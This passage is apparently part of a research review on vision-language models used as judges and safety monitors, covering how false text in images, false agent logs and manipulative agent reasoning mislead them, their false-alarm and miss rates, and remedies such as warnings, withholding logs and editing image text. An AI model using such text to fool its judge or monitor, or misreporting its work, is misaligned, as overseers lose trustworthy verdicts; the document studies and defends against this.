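| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These figures combine instructions in the image with others in the written prompt or in an earlier image, so they don't isolate the effect of text in the image. Every image contained a cancer, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Clusmann and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content. This didn't solve the problem for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, which is a concern for companies that use the same model as agent and judge.

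In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 video clips of real operations and examinations. They added text stating a false finding, such as that there was no bleeding. They call this prompt injection, but the text didn't instruct the model to do anything, so the test is closer to a typographic attack. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL. When it appeared only in the first frame, accuracy fell to 71% and 39%, respectively.

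False text caused both misses and false alarms. On ten clips with bleeding, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 42% when the text denied the bleeding. On ten clips without bleeding, accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when the text reported it. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess features such as color and flow before giving a verdict. The false text made these assessments less accurate too, and the researchers conclude that it disrupts perception itself. This evidence is weak because a model can generate a false description to fit an answer it has already taken from the text. Measurements inside the network would be a better test.

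In both medical studies, the researchers added the text themselves, and the models date from 2024 or 2025. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how often such attacks happen in practice.

### False alarms and misses on real footage

Researchers have measured models' errors on unaltered camera images. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) labeled 5,909 frames from 65 surveillance videos of crimes and road accidents, then asked models whether each frame showed the event. In *MonitorVLM-v2*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of 35 safety rules, if any, a worker had broken in each of 862 events filmed in an underground mine. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested a model on 140 photographs of workers near excavators; half of the photographs showed a safety violation.

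| Model | Material | Safe cases flagged | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Surveillance frames | 6% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Surveillance frames | 18% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | Surveillance frames | 55% | 22% |
| InstructBLIP | Surveillance frames | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mine events | 25% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mine events | 46% | 43% |
| MonitorVLM-v2 | Mine events | 58% | 25% |
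| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Construction photographs | 89% | 7% |

The percentages for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow from their published precision and recall. In the mine results, a violation also counts as missed if the model named the wrong rule. Wu and colleagues trained MonitorVLM-v2, a small model, on footage from the same mine, while the other two models had no such training.

None of the models had low rates of both missed problems and false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed three quarters of the surveillance frames that showed a crime or accident but flagged nearly every construction photograph. A model that rarely flags anything in one job can therefore raise constant false alarms in another, so a company can't rely on error rates from a different site.

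Misses on single frames matter less if the model notices the event in another frame. Across 950 crime and accident videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged at least one frame in 67% of the videos. The share was 63% for road accidents but only 23% for shootings. The wording of the question also mattered. When Cavasin and colleagues asked a less direct question, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames and found only 17% of the frames that showed the event.

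False alarms were much rarer in ordinary videos. On 50 videos without crimes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged an average of 0.07% of frames for each question, compared with 6% of the frames in crime videos where no crime was visible. Even at the lower rate, a camera sampled once a second, or 86,400 times a day, would produce about 60 false alerts a day for each question. The system reduces this number by saving only the alerts in which the model is most confident.

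### Four months in a mine

Wu and colleagues also ran MonitorVLM-v2 on ten cameras in the mine for four months, after further training on footage from the site. People confirmed 96 violations. The system alone found 64 of them, inspectors alone found seven, and both found the other 25. This is good evidence that the system catches violations that inspectors miss, although it ran all day and the inspectors watched for only 18 hours.

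The trial can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many violations escaped both. A method that biologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate. If the system and the inspectors find violations independently, then

total ≈ found by system × found by inspectors ÷ found by both = 89 × 32 ÷ 25 ≈ 114

The system would then have missed about 25 of 114 violations, or 22%. But violations in dark corners are hard for both to see, so the true total and miss rate are probably higher.

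The false alarm rate in the trial is also unclear. Wu and colleagues report seven incorrect identifications, which is surprisingly few given that the system had flagged 75 of 130 safe events in the earlier test. The extra training may have helped, the safe events in the test may have been unusually difficult, or the count may leave out alerts that reviewers dismissed. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether timestamps, signs or other text in the footage affected the verdicts.

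### Why safe construction scenes looked dangerous

Zhou investigated the false alarms on construction sites with 355 pairs of edited photographs, which showed the same worker close to an excavator in one image and well away from it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a hazard in 85% of the near scenes and 76% of the far ones, but in only 11% when Zhou removed the worker. The false alarms came mainly from the presence of a worker and an excavator together, and not from misleading words. Other models make a similar error when they give a dog four legs because dogs usually have four.

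Zhou measured the log-odds of a "hazard" answer. Adding a distant worker to the scene raised them by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised them by another 0.62. The worker's presence had about 2.4 times as much effect as the worker's distance, which determines whether the scene is dangerous.

On the edited images, a probe could distinguish near from far scenes using the model's internal activity, with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the model's own answers. Zhou concludes that the model encodes the distance but gives it too little weight. This is convincing only for the edited images, because on the real photographs the same probe had an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. The model may not have encoded the distance in those photographs at all.

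The choice of test photographs can hide this problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a hazard in 2% of real photographs with a worker but no excavator, and in 34% of those with an excavator but no worker. A company that used such photographs as its safe examples would greatly underestimate the model's false alarms on a busy site.

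## Trials of remedies

A company whose judge is misled by a false log can warn the judge, withhold the log or train the judge to resist such logs. If the misleading words are in the screenshot, it can edit the screenshot. Any of these changes can also make the judge miss useful information. A judge that rejected everything would never accept a failure, so a trial has to measure how the judge handles correct text and good work as well as false claims.

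### Warnings in the prompt

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, and its measured effect ranges from very small to almost complete. When Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the text, its text preference ratio averaged 16.8%; when they told it to focus on the image, the ratio averaged 14.2%. When photographs came with corrupted passages, the instruction to focus on the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.8% and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's from 28.7% to 34.3%. Averaged over matching, corrupted and irrelevant passages, the gains were only 1.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

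Xu tried a stricter instruction, telling judges of generated video to ignore narration, subtitles, logs and plans because these were not evidence. With a false log, the three open judges still accepted 41% to 63% of the failures, down from 78% to 90%. With the same instruction and no log, they accepted 7% to 17%. The instruction helped even less with good clips whose log denied the event. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 10% of these, up from 8%.

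Zhao and Yang's one-line warning worked much better. With it, a false log changed only 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts, compared with 32 without it. They also tested the warning and two longer prompts on two other judges. One longer prompt asked the judge to describe what visibly changed before answering. The other also told the judge to use the log only where it agreed with the frames. The last two columns of the table show how much a correct log helped, compared with a neutral sentence, on clips in which the robot was losing progress.

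| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy with false log | Qwen3.7 Flash, accuracy with false log | Gemini, gain from correct log | Qwen, gain from correct log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 73% / 83% | 58% / 44% | 11.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Warning | 91% / 94% | 81% / 82% | −1.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Original, second run | 72% / 80% | 58% / 45% | 12.5 points | 20.8 points |
| Describe first | 77% / 78% | 51% / 61% | 7.5 points | 32.5 points |
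| Describe, then check the log | 88% / 90% | 56% / 70% | 6.7 points | 29.2 points |

In each pair of accuracies, the first is for clips in which the robot was losing progress and the second for clips in which it was making progress. The warning gave the best protection, but with it Gemini no longer benefited from correct logs and Qwen benefited less. When the log was a neutral sentence, the longest prompt also lowered Qwen's accuracy on clips of lost progress from 78% to 61%, which makes its gain from correct logs look larger than it was.

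Losing the benefit of a correct log may not matter much here, because these logs only restated one of the two possible answers. A real log might record a dropped object that the camera missed, and a judge that disregarded the log would miss it too. Zhao and Yang didn't test GPT-6.1 Sol with a warning and a correct log, so it is not known how much of that benefit the model lost in reaching its near-perfect result.

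One possible reason the warning worked so much better for GPT-6.1 Sol is that the studies counted different cases. Zhao and Yang counted only clips that the judge had already got right with the frames in both directions, so the judge had clear visual evidence to rely on. Xu counted every failure, including those that a judge accepted without any text. This would explain only part of the gap, since the false log still added 34 to 46 points to Xu's false acceptance rates under the stricter instruction.

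The texts also differed. Xu's log recorded a supposed check that had found the event, while Zhao and Yang's sentence described the robot's progress in general terms. Xu's open judges may also be worse at following instructions, which Deng and colleagues suggest as a reason for their own small effect. Deng and colleagues' standard prompt already warned that the text might contain errors, so the added instruction had less to correct. Nobody has tried the same warnings on all of these judges, so it is unknown how much each explanation matters.

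A warning can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues' study of web agents, tested strong warnings about manipulation and also tried removing the agent's reasoning. These changes reduced the share of verdicts that false reasoning could flip by up to 30% to 40%, but the share of real successes that the judges passed also fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the invented example with 160 successful payments, a 15-point drop would mean 24 more false rejections. In Cai and colleagues' terms, such a remedy raises the judge's threshold, c, but barely changes its ability to tell good work from bad, d′.

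### Describing the image before reading the text

A judge can't follow text that it hasn't received. In September 2026, Lai and Huang tested a method that makes two calls to the same model M:

description = M(image, question)
answer = M(question, text, description)

The first call doesn't include the text, so the text can't affect what the model reports seeing. The second call includes the text and the description from the first call, but not the image. Its instructions favor the description if the model's confidence in the first call was above 70% and the description contradicts the text. They allow the model to rely on the text or on general knowledge if that confidence was below 40%, or if the model reported in the first call that the evidence wasn't visible.

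Lai and Huang used 499 generated pictures of scenes that contradict common sense. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer and a false sentence that supported the usual answer. One picture shows someone adding salt to coffee, and the false sentence mentions sugar. GPT-5.1 answered "sugar" when it received the picture, question and false sentence together, but "salt" when it described the picture first.

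The table gives accuracy when the text was false. In the "text in both calls" version, the first call also received the text. In the "description only" version, Lai and Huang scored the description itself as the answer.

| Model | One call | Description only | Two calls, text in both | Two calls, text withheld from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
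| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Splitting the task into two calls accounted for most of GPT-5.1's rise in accuracy from 7.9% to 84.2%. It reached 63.7% when both calls included the text, and withholding the text from the first call added the other 20.5 points. Withholding the text added only 3.5 to 8.2 points for four of the other models, and it lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 5.2 points. Qwen3-Instruct did best with a single call.

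With the second call, every model scored 20 to 44 points higher than with the description alone. Some of that gain may come from turning a long description into a short answer. The rules for the second call also mattered. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8% with a version that described the picture and then answered, without a rule to prefer what the model had seen.

A company could get much of the benefit of the two-call method with a single call. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5% with a single prompt to list the visual and written evidence separately before answering, and 57.3% with a prompt to ignore conflicting text. The two-call method took about 1.5 times as long as a single call.

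The very low starting figure for GPT-5.1 depends on which model wrote the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1's accuracy with one call was 68.0%, not 7.9%. The two-call method still raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 85.0%, but it lowered accuracy for the other three models tested, from 89% to 85% for Gemini 2.5, from 88% to 72% for Kimi-K2.5 and from 84% to 68% for Qwen3-Instruct. Lai and Huang recommend testing the method on a small set of cases with the same model and the same source of text.

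The questions also make the results harder to interpret. Many are about what is usual, such as which utensil people typically use for soup, but the answer scored as correct is whatever the picture shows. If the picture shows a fork, a model that answers "spoon" has answered the literal question reasonably. This may partly explain why the models scored only 9% to 56% on these pictures when given no text, and why a true description of the scene lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8%. Describing the picture first may help partly because it makes clear that the question is about the picture. Even so, GPT-5.1 does follow false text. On ordinary photographs, where the usual answer is also the correct one, false text lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%.

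### Showing a judge only the relevant evidence

Xu proposes withholding the log from some judgments. In "least-privilege judging", whoever writes a requirement also records what kind of evidence can settle it, and the judge receives only that evidence. For example, the judge gets the frames to decide whether a person drinks from a mug, and the log to decide whether the agent made a plan before generating the clip. A requirement about sound would go to a judge with the audio track.

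Xu tested this in the simulated repair loop, which started from 36 failed clips. The unit in the cost column is the price of generating one clip.

| Judge | Evidence shown | True pass rate | Cost per failed clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 28% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 86% | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 75% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log with the smaller judge's verdict | 31% | 0.50 |
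| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 92% | 1.53 |

With the smaller judge, the cost tripled because the system repaired clips that it had previously approved. The cost per correct clip, calculated by dividing the cost by the true pass rate, was about 1.29 both with and without the log. With the larger judge, it rose from 1.33 with the log to 1.66 without it, probably because that judge rejects more good clips when it sees only the frames.

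Withholding the frames reduced accuracy only slightly in judgments about the agent's process. Xu tested four requirements about process on 70 clips each. With only the log, Qwen3-VL-8B judged three of them correctly on every clip. On the fourth, whether the agent had made a plan first, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 93% when it also had the frames, a difference of about three clips.

The method has a clear advantage over a warning, because a log that the judge never receives can't affect its verdict. However, it doesn't improve how well the judge perceives images, so both judges still accepted some of the failures. The method also relies on someone assigning each requirement to the right evidence.

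How much a judge loses without the log depends on whether the images contain the answer. Xu's clips contained it because Xu had dropped the unclear ones. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agent's reasoning made many judges pass fewer real successes, perhaps because screenshots of a web task often leave out part of what happened. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no such loss when it trained 9-billion-parameter judges on code and video from games, either with or without the log of actions and reasoning. Both versions reached 70.2% agreement on 3,327 comparisons. The judges trained without the log had learned to work without it, whereas a judge that has only been prompted may rely on one.

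*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also separates requirements that need different kinds of evidence. It tests its system on 100 runs of a personal assistant, with tasks such as checking a user's subscriptions, and reports results for 411 requirements about the agent's process separately from those for 2,175 requirements about the outcome.

### References that a judge writes for itself

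A judge can also answer the question itself first and use that answer as a reference when choosing between two others. Zou and colleagues tested this with judges including GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 26.3% to 31.8% when they preferred the less informative answer, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% when they preferred the more informative one. Overall accuracy dropped from 66.5% to 65.1%.

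The side effect occurs because a reference never contains everything that is true. In one case, the judge rejected an answer that correctly described the position of a sign because the judge's own reference hadn't mentioned the sign. An inspector could likewise reject a correct report for including a detail that the inspector hadn't written down.

Zou and colleagues then changed how the judge makes the reference. In their method, called BIRCH, the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into a reference, and compares the originals with it. The reference therefore covers the details the candidates raise. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 75.8%, with gains on both kinds of pair. It still agreed with people only 45.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative answer, which is worse than choosing at random. BIRCH also took about twice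 as long in a test on one open model.

Andrade and colleagues' two-step procedure uses a more general reference. The judge sees only the request and the first screenshot, then describes how people normally do the task. As in Lai and Huang's first call, the agent's claims can't influence this description because the judge writes it before seeing them. The procedure raised accuracy by up to 14 points, and the better verdicts also helped agents while they were still working. When the judge supervised UI-TARS on desktop tasks, the agent's completion rate rose by 5 points, and a web agent gained 9 points.

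### Training against text bias

Training can change how much a model relies on text without adding a step to each judgment. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on just 1,000 examples, divided equally among five types: text-only questions, image questions without a passage, and image questions with a matching, corrupted or irrelevant passage.

| Model | No passage | Matching passage | Corrupted passage | Irrelevant passage |
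|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Accuracy with corrupted passages rose by 43 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 32 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Both models lost about five points with matching passages, so they had become somewhat less likely to use helpful text. The text-only examples limited this loss. Without them, but with the same total number of examples, LLaVA-NeXT-7B tended to reject text whether it was right or wrong.

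The training examples and these test questions came from the same collection of photographs, so the results may overstate the benefit elsewhere. The gains varied on other material. Averaged over the three kinds of passage, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on website brands and from 51.1% to 56.2% on documents, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematical figures. Neither model trained on agents' logs, which a judge may believe for different reasons.

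*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) changes the training objective instead of the examples. It proposes two methods, one for instruction tuning and one for training on preferences, that discourage a model from relying too heavily on text. A company that can only use a closed model through an API can't change the model's training objective.

### Editing the words in the picture

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, describe a remedy for misleading words in the image that works with closed models. In August 2026 they tested it on four models, including GPT-4.1 mini. The model first lists the words it can read, and separate software locates them. The model then selects any words that might affect its answer, and an image editor replaces them with words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture. QuISE does this twice with different replacements, which gives three answers:

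y₀ = answer to the original image
y₁, y₂ = answers to the two edited images

If y₁ and y₂ are the same valid answer, QuISE uses it. Otherwise it returns y₀.

Lu and colleagues replaced the words after finding that their meaning mattered much more than their appearance. On 600 pictures with misleading words, two models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Mild changes to the words' appearance, such as blur or a new font, raised this to 64.6%. Changing or removing the words' meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% the models scored on the original pictures without the added words.

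In the main test, each model answered questions about 8,558 pictures with misleading words. QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the words caused and spoiled 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0%. Prompting the models to look for suspicious text before answering corrected 19% to 29% of the errors and spoiled 2% to 13% of the correct answers. On another 3,002 questions about aircraft, food and everyday objects, which didn't require reading, QuISE spoiled none of the correct answers from the three models tested.

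Both QuISE and deleting the selected words can lower a model's score when the answer is written in the picture. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs that contained no misleading words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 80% of its original score with QuISE and about 40% with deletion. The low rate of spoiled answers in the main test doesn't reflect this loss, because the model did best there by ignoring the added words.

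For example, if the question is how much a company owes on an invoice, QuISE may replace the printed total because it might affect the answer. The model should then usually give different answers for the two edited copies, or none, and QuISE will return its answer to the original. That answer is not protected from a misleading figure elsewhere on the page. If the model makes the same guess from both edited copies, QuISE will replace a correct reading with that guess.

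Other ways of hiding text have the same weakness. Xu blurred all the text that software detected in video frames. When the subtitles were false, this lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's false acceptance rate from 50% to 14%, the same rate as without subtitles. It worked because seeing whether a person drinks doesn't require reading subtitles. The same blur would remove the amount, supplier and account number from an invoice, and the error banner from a checkout page. Dyslexify, which switches off the attention heads that carry information about written words, also makes the encoder worse at reading.

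Describing the frames first worked less well against subtitles than blurring the subtitles did. In Xu's test, it lowered the false acceptance rate only to 28%, and the share of good clips that the judge accepted fell from 97% to 77%. The description can repeat the subtitle, so the misleading claim can still reach the final judgment. Lai and Huang's method would have the same problem with a false statement printed on an invoice.

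### An agent that says it paid an invoice

Suppose an agent reports that it has paid an invoice for €1,240. The company has the invoice, screenshots of the payment form and the bank's record of the account. Following Xu's approach, the company would divide the job into requirements and decide in advance which evidence settles each one, rather than give everything to one judge and ask whether the agent did the job.

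| Requirement | Evidence | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is addressed to the company and isn't marked as a copy | Invoice | Agent's report and log |
| The amount, account and reference are known | Invoice | Agent's report, log and payment form |
| The agent entered the same details | Screenshot of the completed form | Agent's report and log |
| The bank made the payment | Bank record | Agent's report and all screenshots |
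| The company paid only once | Bank record | Agent's report and all screenshots |

A vision-language model reads the amount, account number and reference from the invoice. In a separate call, it reads the same three details from the form. An ordinary program compares the two sets, then searches the bank record for a matching payment. Researchers use a similar method to grade agents, running code that checks the state of the software.

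If the bank declined the card, the program finds no payment and the requirement fails. The log's "payment complete" and the grey label on the progress bar can't change this result, because the program doesn't use either as evidence. The error banner is still useful because it can show a person why the payment failed.

Suppose the invoice is for €1,240, but the agent typed €1,420 by mistake and the bank paid it. The log correctly records a successful payment, and the confirmation page looks normal. A judge that had just read "€1,420" in the log might report the same figure from the invoice. The model in this set-up reads the invoice without knowing what the agent paid, so it should return €1,240, and the program will find the difference.

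The company should also check that the model reads the invoice. For 200 old invoices, it can repeat the first call twice, once without the document and once with an invoice from another supplier. The model should report the missing document in the first case and return the other invoice's amount in the second. This check matters because Zou and colleagues found that removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by only one point.

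This check works especially well for exact amounts, because a model can often guess a yes-or-no answer without the image but is very unlikely to guess €1,240. If it returns the correct amount without the invoice, it must be getting the figure from somewhere else, perhaps a file name or the task description. If it reports that the invoice is missing in all 200 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The check doesn't detect misread digits, so the company also needs to compare the model's readings with people's readings of the same invoices.

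The bank record can also be misleading. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that when a coded check and a visual one disagreed, the code was often right if the evidence was in a file or a program's internal state. But the code could also count a related signal as the result or miss a confirmation that had just appeared on the screen. Here, the program might count a payment that the bank has scheduled but not made, or search the record before the bank has updated it. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA combines screen checks and code checks using rules that depend on where the evidence came from. A company could likewise treat the bank record as the main evidence of payment, search it again later if the screen doesn't match, and send the case to a person if the two still conflict.

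Some risks remain because the invoice comes from outside the company. It might be a forgery with a criminal's account number, which the model would read correctly. Nobody can tell from the invoice alone whether the account belongs to the supplier, but earlier payments in the bank record may help. The page might also contain an instruction to approve the payment. The model can't approve it in this set-up, because it only reads values and the program makes the decision, but the instruction could still lead it to report a wrong value.
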